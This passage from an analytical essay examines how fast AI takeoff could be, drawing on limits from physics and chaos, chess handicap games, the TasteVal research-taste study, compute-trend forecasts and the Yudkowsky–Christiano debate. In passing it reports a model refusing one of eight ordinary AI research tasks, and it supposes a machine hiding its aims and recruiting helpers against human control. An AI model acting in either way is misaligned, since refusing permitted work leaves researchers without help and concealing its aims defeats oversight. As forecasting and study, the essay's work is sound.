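Amodei in effect expects the pilots-and-planes formula to fit at first and replacement to become easier later. For example, scientists might learn to do experiments in a dish that used to require live animals, or find ways to make clinical trials less necessary. A commenter in *dario amodei machines of loving grace* doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. Amodei doesn't claim there is no way, but he assumes that enough of each bottleneck will remain for five to ten years to keep change well short of instant transformation. This is a judgement about particular fields, and he argues for it in detail mainly in biology, which he knows best.

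### Limits on any possible mind

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to a superintelligence however it worked:

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Physics | How fast signals travel, how fast matter can compute, how much energy it takes to erase information, and how much information fits in a finite space |
| Real time | Experiments on things that nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as organisms, economies and the weather |
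| Handling matter | Which arrangements of matter anyone can produce with finite space and energy, and how quickly |
| Knowledge and control | How well anyone can predict or steer a system from incomplete, imprecise measurements |
| Complexity | Problems that take impractical amounts of computing |
| Logic | Questions that no procedure can answer, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop |

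They add that these limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. One reason is that we are nowhere near some of them. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per arithmetic operation, more than 200 million times as much. Each operation erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but engineers still have a lot of room to make chips more efficient.

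Computational complexity used to look like a tighter limit on what greater intelligence could achieve. For many problems, the best known methods need several times as much computing whenever the problem gets slightly larger, so a mind with a thousand times our computing power might handle only slightly larger problems than we can. The Exponential Time Hypothesis supported this argument until it was refuted in October 2026. Limits argued from the hypothesis have now lost that support, although the refutation offers no useful speed-up for problems of realistic size.

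The open question of P versus NP is whether we can quickly solve every problem whose solutions we can quickly check. Most computer scientists think we can't, but *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that even a proof of this would rule out only a fast method that worked exactly on every case. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is a standard example of such a hard problem, yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip.

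The essayist Gwern adds in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionate effects. A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent scores only about 64% per game, but would almost always win a hundred-game match. Markets and wars can also reward a slight advantage over a rival, even when neither side can solve the underlying problem perfectly.

### Why better measurements buy so little in a chaotic system

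Chaos is a firmer limit. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how uncertainty grows when a ball bounces among round disks. Each bounce makes the uncertainty in the ball's position about five times larger, because a ball that hits a curved surface in a slightly different place leaves at a noticeably different angle. If *e* is the error at the start and *D* the width of a disk, the prediction becomes useless after *n* bounces, where *e* × 5ⁿ = *D*. That gives

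*n* = log(*D*/*e*)/log 5

For disks 2.5 centimetres wide, the results are:

| Error at the start | Bounces before the error is as wide as a disk |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2.0 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.4 |
| 0.01 millimetres | 4.9 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

Measuring the ball's position ten times more accurately lets a player predict about 1.4 more bounces (log 10/log 5), however accurate the measurement already was. To predict twelve bounces instead of two, the player would need to know the position ten million times more accurately.

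Weather forecasters have even less to gain. Their day-to-day forecasts now have some skill up to about ten days ahead. *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* describes how researchers ran 12 real cases through a global weather model, reducing the uncertainty in the starting data in steps to a thousandth of its present level. If the model is accurate enough, perfect data would add only four or five days, nearly all of them from the first tenfold improvement. Errors in small features such as storm clouds grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, so removing the last tiny errors hardly helps.

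AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that intelligence has diminishing returns in chaotic systems, though a superintelligence could still predict averages and probabilities better than humans do. For example, we can estimate how often it rains in London even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given afternoon next year.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments of this kind would apply equally to humans. We live in the same chaotic world as other animals, yet we make far more ambitious plans than they do.

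A commenter on the forum version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replies that a capable agent would avoid situations in which it needed such predictions. It could also keep correcting the system's course. If a player could nudge the ball back into place after every bounce, a one-millimetre error would never grow beyond five millimetres, and the player would only need to predict one bounce at a time. Chaos therefore limits constant steering much less than it limits plans that can't be revised, and a fast mind should be especially good at constant steering.

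### Chess without a queen

Chess games in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces offer a rare chance to measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used them to test the idea that a sufficiently intelligent AI could overcome any disadvantage. Even the chess engine Stockfish couldn't reliably beat titotal, an amateur, when it started without its queen.

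Programs have since become much better at this. In 2024, the best official result for a program starting without a knight against grandmasters in rapid chess was still only 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games*). Specialised versions of Leela Chess Zero, a program that uses a neural network, now do better with larger handicaps. The results below come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, has a rating of about 2800.

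| Leela starts without | Human's time for the game | Opponent | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
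| A queen, against an opponent without a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 at fast chess | Lost 14–20 |
| A queen | Bullet chess, usually about a minute | Nakamura | Drew the match |

Xiong was the only player to beat Leela overall in the queen-for-knight challenge, although several other grandmasters tried. Players below FIDE Master level (a title that usually requires a rating of 2300) generally can't win a fast match even with a full extra queen, according to *Queen for Knight challenge*.

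More time helps the human a great deal. Leela's performance rating was 2909 against grandmasters who had three minutes, but only 2321 against players who had ninety, even though it moved quickly in both. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, a human rated about 2400 would be an even match for Leela without a rook, and one rated about 2600 for Leela without a knight. Leela won mostly by avoiding exchanges and keeping positions complicated until the human made a mistake. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook ahead beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

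Much of the improvement since titotal's experiment came from better modelling of how people play. A commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* explains that ordinary programs choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly, so in a lost position they give up most of their attacking chances. The version that plays without a queen was trained against a model of strong human players and learned to set problems they often get wrong. In games without a queen, Stockfish's great skill at normal chess was much less useful than skill at exploiting human errors.

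These results don't measure how far intelligence can make up for a lack of resources outside chess. A player without a queen still has about three quarters of the opponent's material (30 points against 39 by the usual count), while a new AI system might own nothing. The Leela programs had also played more than a million games against people and other opponents by December 2025, but many important contests happen only once.

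Chess also has fixed rules that both sides know. In the real world, people can call in allies, consult other AIs or turn a machine off. A machine could hide its aims, earn money and recruit helpers, which Leela can't do. So it is unclear whether the real world would favour the more intelligent side more or less than chess does.

### Can better judgement replace experiments?

If a shortage of experiments slows research, researchers who choose their experiments well will lose less time to it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this part of what scientists call research taste. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from programming skill, they had each person or model design experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments. Each attempt could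 use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU.

The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared models with the best human attempt. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) on seven tasks; it refused an eighth. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert, mostly salary. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

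Even a factor of 2.3 would matter. In the earlier example of a ten-year project, thinking a hundred times faster made the whole project 4.8 times as fast. If better judgement also cut the two years of waiting by a factor of 2.3, the project would take about eleven months and run 10.5 times as fast. However, this estimate applies a result from small AI experiments to a whole project. A biologist with excellent judgement could run fewer experiments, but each would still take as long as the cells need to grow.

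Unlike most research, the tasks also came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks, chance could explain the drop. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, so they could ignore small improvements that might be luck. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely checked for this variation.

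None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new component. None of the human submissions did either, so the test provides little evidence about whether models or humans would be better at inventing something.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to study. Anthropic separately tests whether a model can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Human researchers agree with the answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The test measures agreement with researchers rather than who turns out to be right, but the result is a reason not to assume that AI judgement is already superhuman throughout research.

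### Does power come from minds or from their surroundings?

Some sceptics think the discussion overrates individual minds. The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski argued this in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, using examples of animals resisting more intelligent humans. Einstein would have had trouble getting an unwilling cat into a carrier. When Australian soldiers went after emus with machine guns in 1932, the birds scattered and the soldiers failed.

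The emus' victory didn't last. Australia kept paying bounties to local hunters, who claimed more than 57,000 in six months of 1934. People also mostly control where cats live and when they breed. Cegłowski is right that intelligence doesn't guarantee success in any particular encounter, but his examples don't show that it has little effect over time. The emu example does support the weaker point that people succeeded with an institution, the bounty system, after a direct attack had failed.

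Chollet's doubts about what one exceptional mind could achieve also centre on institutions. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that most of our intelligence is outside our brains, in books, tools, computers and the habits of our civilisation. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, adds that even the large technology companies that use their own products to build better ones are a tiny part of the world economy and depend entirely on the rest of it.

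One reply is that a machine could read the same books, use the same software and hire the same companies as we do, so dependence on civilisation would limit it only as much as it limits us. This is a persuasive argument that a machine would have access to these resources, but it would still have to wait for factories and suppliers.

Chollet's claim that exceptional intelligence brings little extra achievement also fits the evidence poorly. In a long American study, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues followed people who had scored in the top 1% for mathematical ability at about age 13. Those in the top quarter of this group went on to earn more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter. Returns to intelligence evidently continue to the top of the human range, at least in science, but the study can't measure how large they are beyond it.

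*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a more detailed account of why change might be slow. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them, and expect the later stages to take decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Testing and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people owe their power more to technology than to biology, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

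AI may spread faster than electricity did because much of it needs no new buildings. Amodei imagines a system that can use a keyboard, mouse and screen, so it could take over a remote worker's job without any change to the office. The cost should also fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task drops at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. These arguments are strongest for office work and give much less reason to expect a hospital to adopt a new treatment sooner.

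Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there are many tasks in which AI could far surpass trained people with good tools. The mathematical results of 2026 count heavily against this, at least in mathematics, where people had computers and decades to work with. But they also predicted, more specifically, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both tasks depend on how predictable people are, which more intelligence can't change.

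## How does the choice of model change forecasts of AI progress?

Most forecasters of advanced AI give a date for human-level AI. Some also predict how long takeoff will last and how much warning people will get from weaker systems. Whether forecasters accept the chimpanzee comparison or the general-capacity view strongly affects what they expect from takeoff but has little effect on their dates.

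### Would AI leap because our ancestors did?

Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden takeoff begins with how similar our brains are to those of chimpanzees. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our effect on the environment. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it can't have added many since our lineages split. Our ancestors did not evolve separate abilities for chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, yet brains selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people can also build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky infers that for some possible mind designs, a small change produces a huge gain in general ability. Evolution produced one such change without foresight, so AI developers might come across one too.

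The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already explained the leap differently in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, which depends little on the ability to design technology or do science. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if the group gains a great deal. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. When circumstances changed and such abilities began to help animals survive and breed, those abilities could evolve quickly.

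AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can. If some simple change would make AI much more general, Christiano expects them to adopt it early, while their systems are still weak in other ways, even if it makes those systems more expensive or slower. Usefulness should then rise fairly smoothly. He adds that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world.

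Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay line by line in 2021. He pointed out that a technology can be nearly complete and still achieve very little. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also expected laws and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from showing up in economic statistics. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would change little if approval still took months. On this view, economic growth could stay on trend until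 an AI was powerful enough to get around these obstacles.

His best objection is that Christiano's explanation of the human leap removes one reason to expect a jump in AI progress but doesn't establish that progress will be smooth. To predict smooth progress, Christiano also needs evidence about how ability rises when somebody does select for it. Most of that evidence comes from other technologies, where sudden jumps are rare but do happen.

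*Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that developers might also miss simple improvements. Most AI researchers gave up on neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons* (1969). The post gives only 30% confidence to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AIs. It also notes that developers specify only the broad outline of a neural network and let training fill in the details, so they understand their own designs less well than engineers in most fields do. If a new idea makes better use of computing power, finding it later produces a bigger jump, because developers will have more computing power ready to apply to it.

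A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* replies that simple changes must have made apes better at culture, since humans evolved, and that the question is whether developers would fail to find the equivalent. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope likewise argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. This seems the right way to narrow the dispute, because the human case is good evidence that small changes can have large effects but much weaker evidence that people looking for such changes will find them late and all at once.

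### Byrnes and the missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes (2025) makes the evolution argument more specific in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes, who studies the brain to prepare for AI that works like it, thinks that people have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The instructions for building a brain have to fit in our rather small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units that look broadly alike, and people went on to invent farming, science and rockets with the same design. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered after decades of research.

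Byrnes thinks large language models lack this core and will never reach superintelligence. They gain ability quickly by imitating human text, but he expects them to struggle once they have absorbed what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself from the start, as AlphaZero did. Programs like AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get far beyond it. Byrnes therefore expects most of the difficulty to come before brain-like AI does anything impressive.

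From that point, he guesses that superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. He says *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same step. He also guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. These numbers depend on his opinions about what the brain computes, and other researchers could reasonably estimate them to be thousands of times higher.

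Bostrom's account of takeoff helps to explain the difference from *AI 2027*. Bostrom treats the rate of improvement in a system's intelligence as the effort people and machines put into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In *AI 2027*, improving AI gets harder, but AIs that do research increase the total research effort faster than the difficulty grows. Byrnes expects improvement to become easy once somebody has the right algorithm, so he would expect a sudden takeoff even if AI contributed nothing to its own development.

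Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm by pointing out that valuable discoveries sometimes take a long time. People were surprisingly slow to put wheels on suitcases, and in 2025 the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. He also asks those who expect a smooth takeoff what would hold a human-level system back for years if speed, copying and larger networks are all easy ways to improve it. A smooth takeoff would require some such obstacle, and he can't think of one. His question is fair, but his failure to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that there isn't one.

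As Byrnes said, an important result such as the Riemann hypothesis can go unproved for 167 years, but a mathematician eventually proved it with the help of a language model. Byrnes had expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines, and not become autonomous researchers. The mathematics of autumn 2026 counts heavily against that. His own test of general intelligence is harder: an AI must found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. But if language models become good researchers first, they may well discover the missing algorithm. Byrnes considers this possible and says it wouldn't much change what he expects afterwards.

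Byrnes uses the gap between humans and chimpanzees to argue that takeoff will be sudden, but he expects the resulting superintelligence to surpass us mostly in speed and numbers. He imagines something like "a million super-speed telepathic scaled-up John von Neumann clones", which has more in common with Amodei's country of geniuses than with a mind whose ideas we could never learn.

### Forecasts that count inputs

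Other forecasters start from what goes into AI and extend the trends. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors, each averaged over roughly the last decade or longer:

| What grows | Growth each year |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times |
| Spending on computing hardware | 2.5 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times |
| All three together (1.5 × 2.5 × 3) | 11.25 times |

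Genewein and colleagues round this down to ten as a conservative estimate and warn that each factor is uncertain. If effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, it grows about 180,000-fold in five years. If spending stopped growing and the other trends continued, it would grow 4.5-fold a year, or about 1,800-fold in five years. If instead algorithms improved sixfold a year, as one study they cite estimates for recent models, it would grow 22.5-fold a year, or nearly six million-fold in five years. Two people with the same view of superintelligence could therefore disagree by a factor of about 3,000 about how much effective compute developers will have in 2031.

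Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a higher rate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that computing power in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, and that better algorithms contribute a factor of 3. Improvements after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason for longer, contribute another factor of 3. Multiplying the three factors gives about 40, which they describe as more than 30 times a year. The factor for improvements after the main training is an informal estimate by Anthropic, so it deserves less confidence than the others.

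Their main argument is about research. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they calculate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than humans'. If human research grew 4% a year, 500 times that would be 2,000%, so AI's contribution would multiply by 21 each year. If AI started at 1% of what human researchers do, it would match them in about 18 months and do about 20 times as much a year later.

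MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. Nuclear fission would have been discovered about 200 days before the first test of an atomic bomb, and people would have walked on the Moon in 1929. They expect progress to be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower in drug development and particle physics, which need long or expensive experiments.

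This is a very pure form of the general-capacity view, because it treats human and machine thought as a single quantity that can be added up. The result depends on how much extra thought speeds up progress. If minds duplicate each other's work, so that the pace of progress grows only with the square root of their number, a tenfold faster pace requires a hundred times the labour instead of ten times. But at a growth rate of 21 times a year, the extra factor of ten takes only nine more months. As long as that growth continued, duplicated effort would delay rapid progress but not prevent it. Waiting for experiments is a much more serious obstacle. If it takes up more than a tenth of the time that research needs, and AI can't shorten it, no amount of thought will make research ten times as fast.

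Genewein and colleagues discuss several other things that could slow the trend:

- High-quality training data may run out, though systems might replace it by learning from their own practice.
- Companies may be unable to keep increasing their spending on hardware at the present rate.
- More advanced models may need much more computing for each task, and AI research or large simulations may use up much of the new supply.
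- Some tasks may still need people, who would then hold back the rest of the economy.
- Current methods may reach their natural limits by the end of this decade.

Genewein and colleagues also consider what would happen if AI sped up AI research. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes a year and the time halves with each one after that, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical system can do that, so they expect growth of this kind to level off eventually, but they say nobody knows when.

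They describe four routes to superintelligence without committing to one picture of it: larger versions of human-level AI, new paradigms, large groups of AI agents, and AI that improves itself. These could happen together. Byrnes's forecast follows the second route, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast mostly follows the first and third.

A forecast based on counting inputs can still predict a fast takeoff. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees'. Making a network three times larger and training it on three times as much data would take about nine times the computing power, which developers would reach in about a year if computing power grew tenfold a year. The comparison is crude, but it shows that smooth progress could very quickly cover a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2023 forecast of this kind by the researcher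 Tom Davidson. In it, coding tools first do perhaps 1% of the work of creating the next AI, and later systems do more and more. AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in about three years, without any sudden break in progress.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on 20 November 2026 that time horizons on its tasks, mostly in software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

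It is easy to extend this trend, but harder to say what length of task would mean that AI could replace a software engineer or a scientist. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months gives these dates:

| Length of task AI completes half the time | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 |
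| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | September 2029 |

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, used to base its forecasts mainly on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they now prefer other methods, partly because they don't know which horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does. Another reason is that people disagree about whether the horizon will double faster over time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, AI would pass every horizon, however long, within three years.

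Their favourite alternative is to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, which they call uplift. They subtract 1, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and extrapolate the growth of the remainder. Suppose engineers now work twice as fast with AI as without it, and that working 20 times as fast would amount to automation. The remainder would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. Uplift is a more direct measure of what the forecasters care about, but it relies on good estimates of how fast the engineers would work without AI.

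The project then changed its forecast because of a METR study of Anthropic. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It measured progress with an index that combines many tests, most with clear goals and checkable answers. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index until October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR estimates that the rate rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

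METR guesses that AI itself caused about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. With progress 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The same calculation gives 1.1 and 2.5 at the extremes of METR's wider range. METR describes the 80% as very uncertain, and 凤凰网 notes that the public version of the report leaves out the specific evidence that more training computation can't explain the acceleration. An index of test scores also measures only part of what research involves.

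Even so, this is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up its own development before it can replace the people doing it. That fits Christiano's expectation that weaker systems will have large effects first. It is also compatible with a later leap, and Yudkowsky had allowed that AI might help inside a laboratory before anything dramatic happened.

On 10 November, all the contributors to the update forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development by a large amount. They defined its arrival as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The contributors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually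 all tasks before 2028.

Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the model?

The forecasts of 2027 and 2040 are for different events. AI might replace the researchers at a leading company long before machines do every job, because many jobs need robots, permission and customers willing to deal with a machine. Erdil's 20% before 2029 is easier to compare with the AI Futures Project's 35–65% before 2028, because the events are similar. Erdil gives a lower probability despite allowing an extra year, so the two forecasts do disagree, but a good deal less than the 13-year gap suggests.

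The pictures behind the main forecasts are roughly as follows:

| Forecaster | What drives takeoff | Picture of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A small change in design that has a huge effect | A gap in quality, widened by speed and self-improvement |
| Christiano | Developers' constant search for usefulness | Compatible with either, as long as slightly weaker AI is nearly as useful |
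| Byrnes | A learning algorithm nobody has found yet | A new kind of learner, then mostly speed and numbers |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Rapid growth in AI research labour | More of a general capacity |
| Genewein and colleagues | Effective compute, along four routes | No single picture |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that speeds up AI research | Mostly more of a general capacity, far beyond the best humans |

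The AI Futures Project's forecasts have shifted by years while its model has stayed much the same. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the project's earlier model, largely because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November update then shortened the forecasts again. Throughout, the forecasters expected broadly the same kind of takeoff, in which AI gradually takes over the work of improving AI, but they changed their estimates of how much AI was already helping and how fast it was getting better.

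The choice of model matters most clearly in Byrnes's forecast. His estimate of at most 30 person-years is smaller than the millions in *AI 2027* by a factor of tens of thousands or more. The gap comes from disagreement about whether intelligence has a simple core, and is too large to come from disagreement about spending or chip prices. Yet in 2025 he expected human-level AI to take probably another five to 25 years, longer than the AI Futures Project expects. His version of the evolution argument implies a more abrupt takeoff, and a less predictable date because somebody still has to find the algorithm.

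So the picture of superintelligence accounts for much of the disagreement about what will happen after human-level AI, and estimates of present trends account for most of the disagreement about when it will arrive. (*Continuing the takeoffs debate* also makes the point that Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect a much faster takeoff than most people do, so their dispute can make the range of opinion look narrower than it is.)

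### A forecast that mixes the models

A forecaster can give each model a weight and average their predictions instead of choosing one. The following example uses invented numbers to forecast whether research will become at least ten times as fast within two years of human-level AI.

Suppose this has a probability of 0.8 if superintelligence would have a gap in quality over us. The probability is 0.4 if machines would mainly be fast copies of minds like ours, and 0.05 if strong bottlenecks, such as slow experiments, would hold back any mind. (In reality there could be both a gap in quality and strong bottlenecks, but the sums are simpler if the three exclude one another.)

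| Model | Probability of the event | Weight, first forecaster | Contribution | Weight, second forecaster | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gap | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Fast copies | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Strong bottlenecks | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 1.0 | **0.45** | 1.0 | **0.30** |

The first forecaster gives the quality gap three times as much weight as the second does, but their forecasts differ by only 15 percentage points. Both give half their weight to fast copies, which adds 20 percentage points to each forecast.

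The two forecasters could have disagreed just as much even if they agreed about the models. If the second forecaster kept the same weights but raised the probability under fast copies from 0.4 to 0.7, the total would also rise from 0.30 to 0.45. The probability under fast copies depends on things people can study, such as how many copies companies could run and how much of research consists of waiting. Measuring these might improve a forecast more than further argument over comparisons with chimpanzees.

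The forecast also depends on how "human-level" is defined. AI's abilities are uneven, so it might be doing most scientific research before it can, for example, interpret photographs as well as a typical person. If "human-level" means matching the typical human at nearly everything, the two years could start after research has already sped up tenfold. A forecaster who expected this would have to raise the probability under every model or choose a different starting point.

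### How far one historical case should move a forecast

Moving from the second set of weights to the first triples the weight on the quality gap, halves the weight on strong bottlenecks, and leaves the weight on fast copies unchanged. By Bayes' rule, the evidence from human evolution would justify this shift if the sudden rise of humans were three times as likely under the quality gap as under fast copies, and six times as likely as under strong bottlenecks.

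Christiano's explanation limits these ratios. If evolution wasn't selecting for technology until late, the human leap would have happened whatever the truth about superintelligence. Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* that the prior probability of his story therefore limits how much anyone can learn about intelligence from the leap. If that prior probability is *s*, the leap had a probability of at least *s* under every model. Its probability under the quality gap is at most 1, so the ratio of its probability under the quality gap to its probability under any other model can't exceed 1/*s*.

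Suppose the leap was certain if the quality gap is right, or if Christiano's story is, and had only a 10% chance otherwise. Its probability under fast copies or strong bottlenecks is then *s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*). Starting from the second forecaster's 0.30, the results are:

| Prior probability of Christiano's story | Probability of the leap under the other two models | Forecast after taking the leap into account |
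|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.30 |

Someone who found the story very unlikely beforehand should adopt the first forecaster's position, while someone who gave it even odds should move by only four percentage points.

Yudkowsky's reply implies that *s* is low. In his exchange with Christiano, he warns that theories often don't deserve much prior probability if they were designed to explain away the few awkward facts we have. That is a good general rule, but the claim that evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability follows from how natural selection works, so it wasn't invented to explain away the evidence. Culture could also explain much of the leap without a gap in quality between individual minds. Setting *s* to at least one half for all such explanations together seems reasonable, so the human case should probably move a forecast like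 this one by a few points.

Forecasters also risk counting the comparison between humans and chimpanzees twice. Most people who take the quality gap seriously do so because they have already thought about that comparison. If that is why they gave the quality gap a weight of 0.3, they shouldn't raise the weight when someone reminds them of the same example. Comparing humans with gorillas or ants instead doesn't add a second piece of evidence for a leap, because each comparison relies on the same event, the rise of humankind.

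Observations of AI itself can be much more informative, because developers are selecting for usefulness and Christiano's explanation no longer applies. Suppose a new AI system made a large leap across nearly every field without a comparable increase in effective compute. If the chance of this in a given year were 50% under the quality gap and 5% under the other two models, seeing it would raise the second forecaster's estimate from 0.30 to 0.54. A year without such a leap would lower the estimate only to about 0.28, because in this example even the quality gap gives a leap only a 50% chance each year.

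## What does each model predict about human control?

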